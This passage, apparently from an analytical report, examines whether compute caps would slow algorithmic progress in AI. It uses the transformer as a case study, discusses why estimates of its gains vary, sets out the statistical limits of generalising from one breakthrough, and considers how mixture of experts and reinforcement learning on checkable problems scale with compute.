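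Barnett expects that compute caps alone would not dramatically slow algorithmic progress, because about half of the improvements he catalogued used less compute than GPT-2's training run. This conflicts with Forethought's conclusion less than it seems to, because he counted which methods researchers could have discovered under a cap, whereas Forethought considered how much those methods would save. Researchers could easily have found the transformer under a cap at GPT-2's level, but if its gain grows with compute, it would have saved much less under that cap than it does now.

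Under a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP, developers would keep the gains they already have at that scale, but those gains would stop growing, though improvements in data could continue.

Forethought is more sceptical of plans that let training runs grow while restraining algorithmic research, such as *AI 2040*, which proposes runs of 10³² FLOP by 2035. Forethought argues that if nobody had invented the transformer by 2026, even a bad implementation would stand out, because it might still be 100 times as efficient as an LSTM, compared with 1,000 times for a good one. Larger runs would make other methods of this kind similarly hard to overlook.

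### How far one case can support a forecast

Estimates of the transformer's own contribution vary too much to settle the question. Ho and colleagues estimate that it produced a gain of 7.2 times, which on a logarithmic scale is about a fifth of all algorithmic progress over nine years, or nearly two years of progress. Gundlach and colleagues attribute 72 per cent of their total to it. If the lower estimate is right, most progress came from other sources, and even a complete account of the transformer would be little help in forecasting the next decade.

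Part of the growing gain may also come from comparing a deep network with a shallow LSTM. If so, that part is due to several improvements that researchers developed separately, and the history looks less like one rare breakthrough.

Even if the 72 per cent is right, a single event is weak evidence of how often such events happen. Gundlach and colleagues cover 2012 to 2023. If changes as large as the transformer arrive at random at a steady rate, one such change in eleven years is consistent, at the 95 per cent confidence level, with anything from one every two years to one every four centuries. Automated research could also change the rate. The transformer is not a random sample either, since researchers study it because it succeeded, and methods that look bad in small runs may never have been published.

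Not all other improvements follow the transformer's pattern. Gundlach and colleagues count mixture of experts as a constant twofold gain, but Forethought cites two studies in which the gain grows with compute. Their estimates differ widely, from sevenfold at 10²² FLOP in one to twentyfold at only 10²⁰ FLOP in the other. The benefit of filtering the training text may instead shrink as compute grows and eventually disappear.

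The most important recent case is reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, which produced today's reasoning models. Forethought thinks it was probably the largest single advance of the last few years. A model has to solve some of the problems before training can reinforce its successes, so the method probably works badly below a certain scale. But nobody has published a curve showing how the method's gain changes with compute, like the one Gundlach and colleagues published for the transformer.
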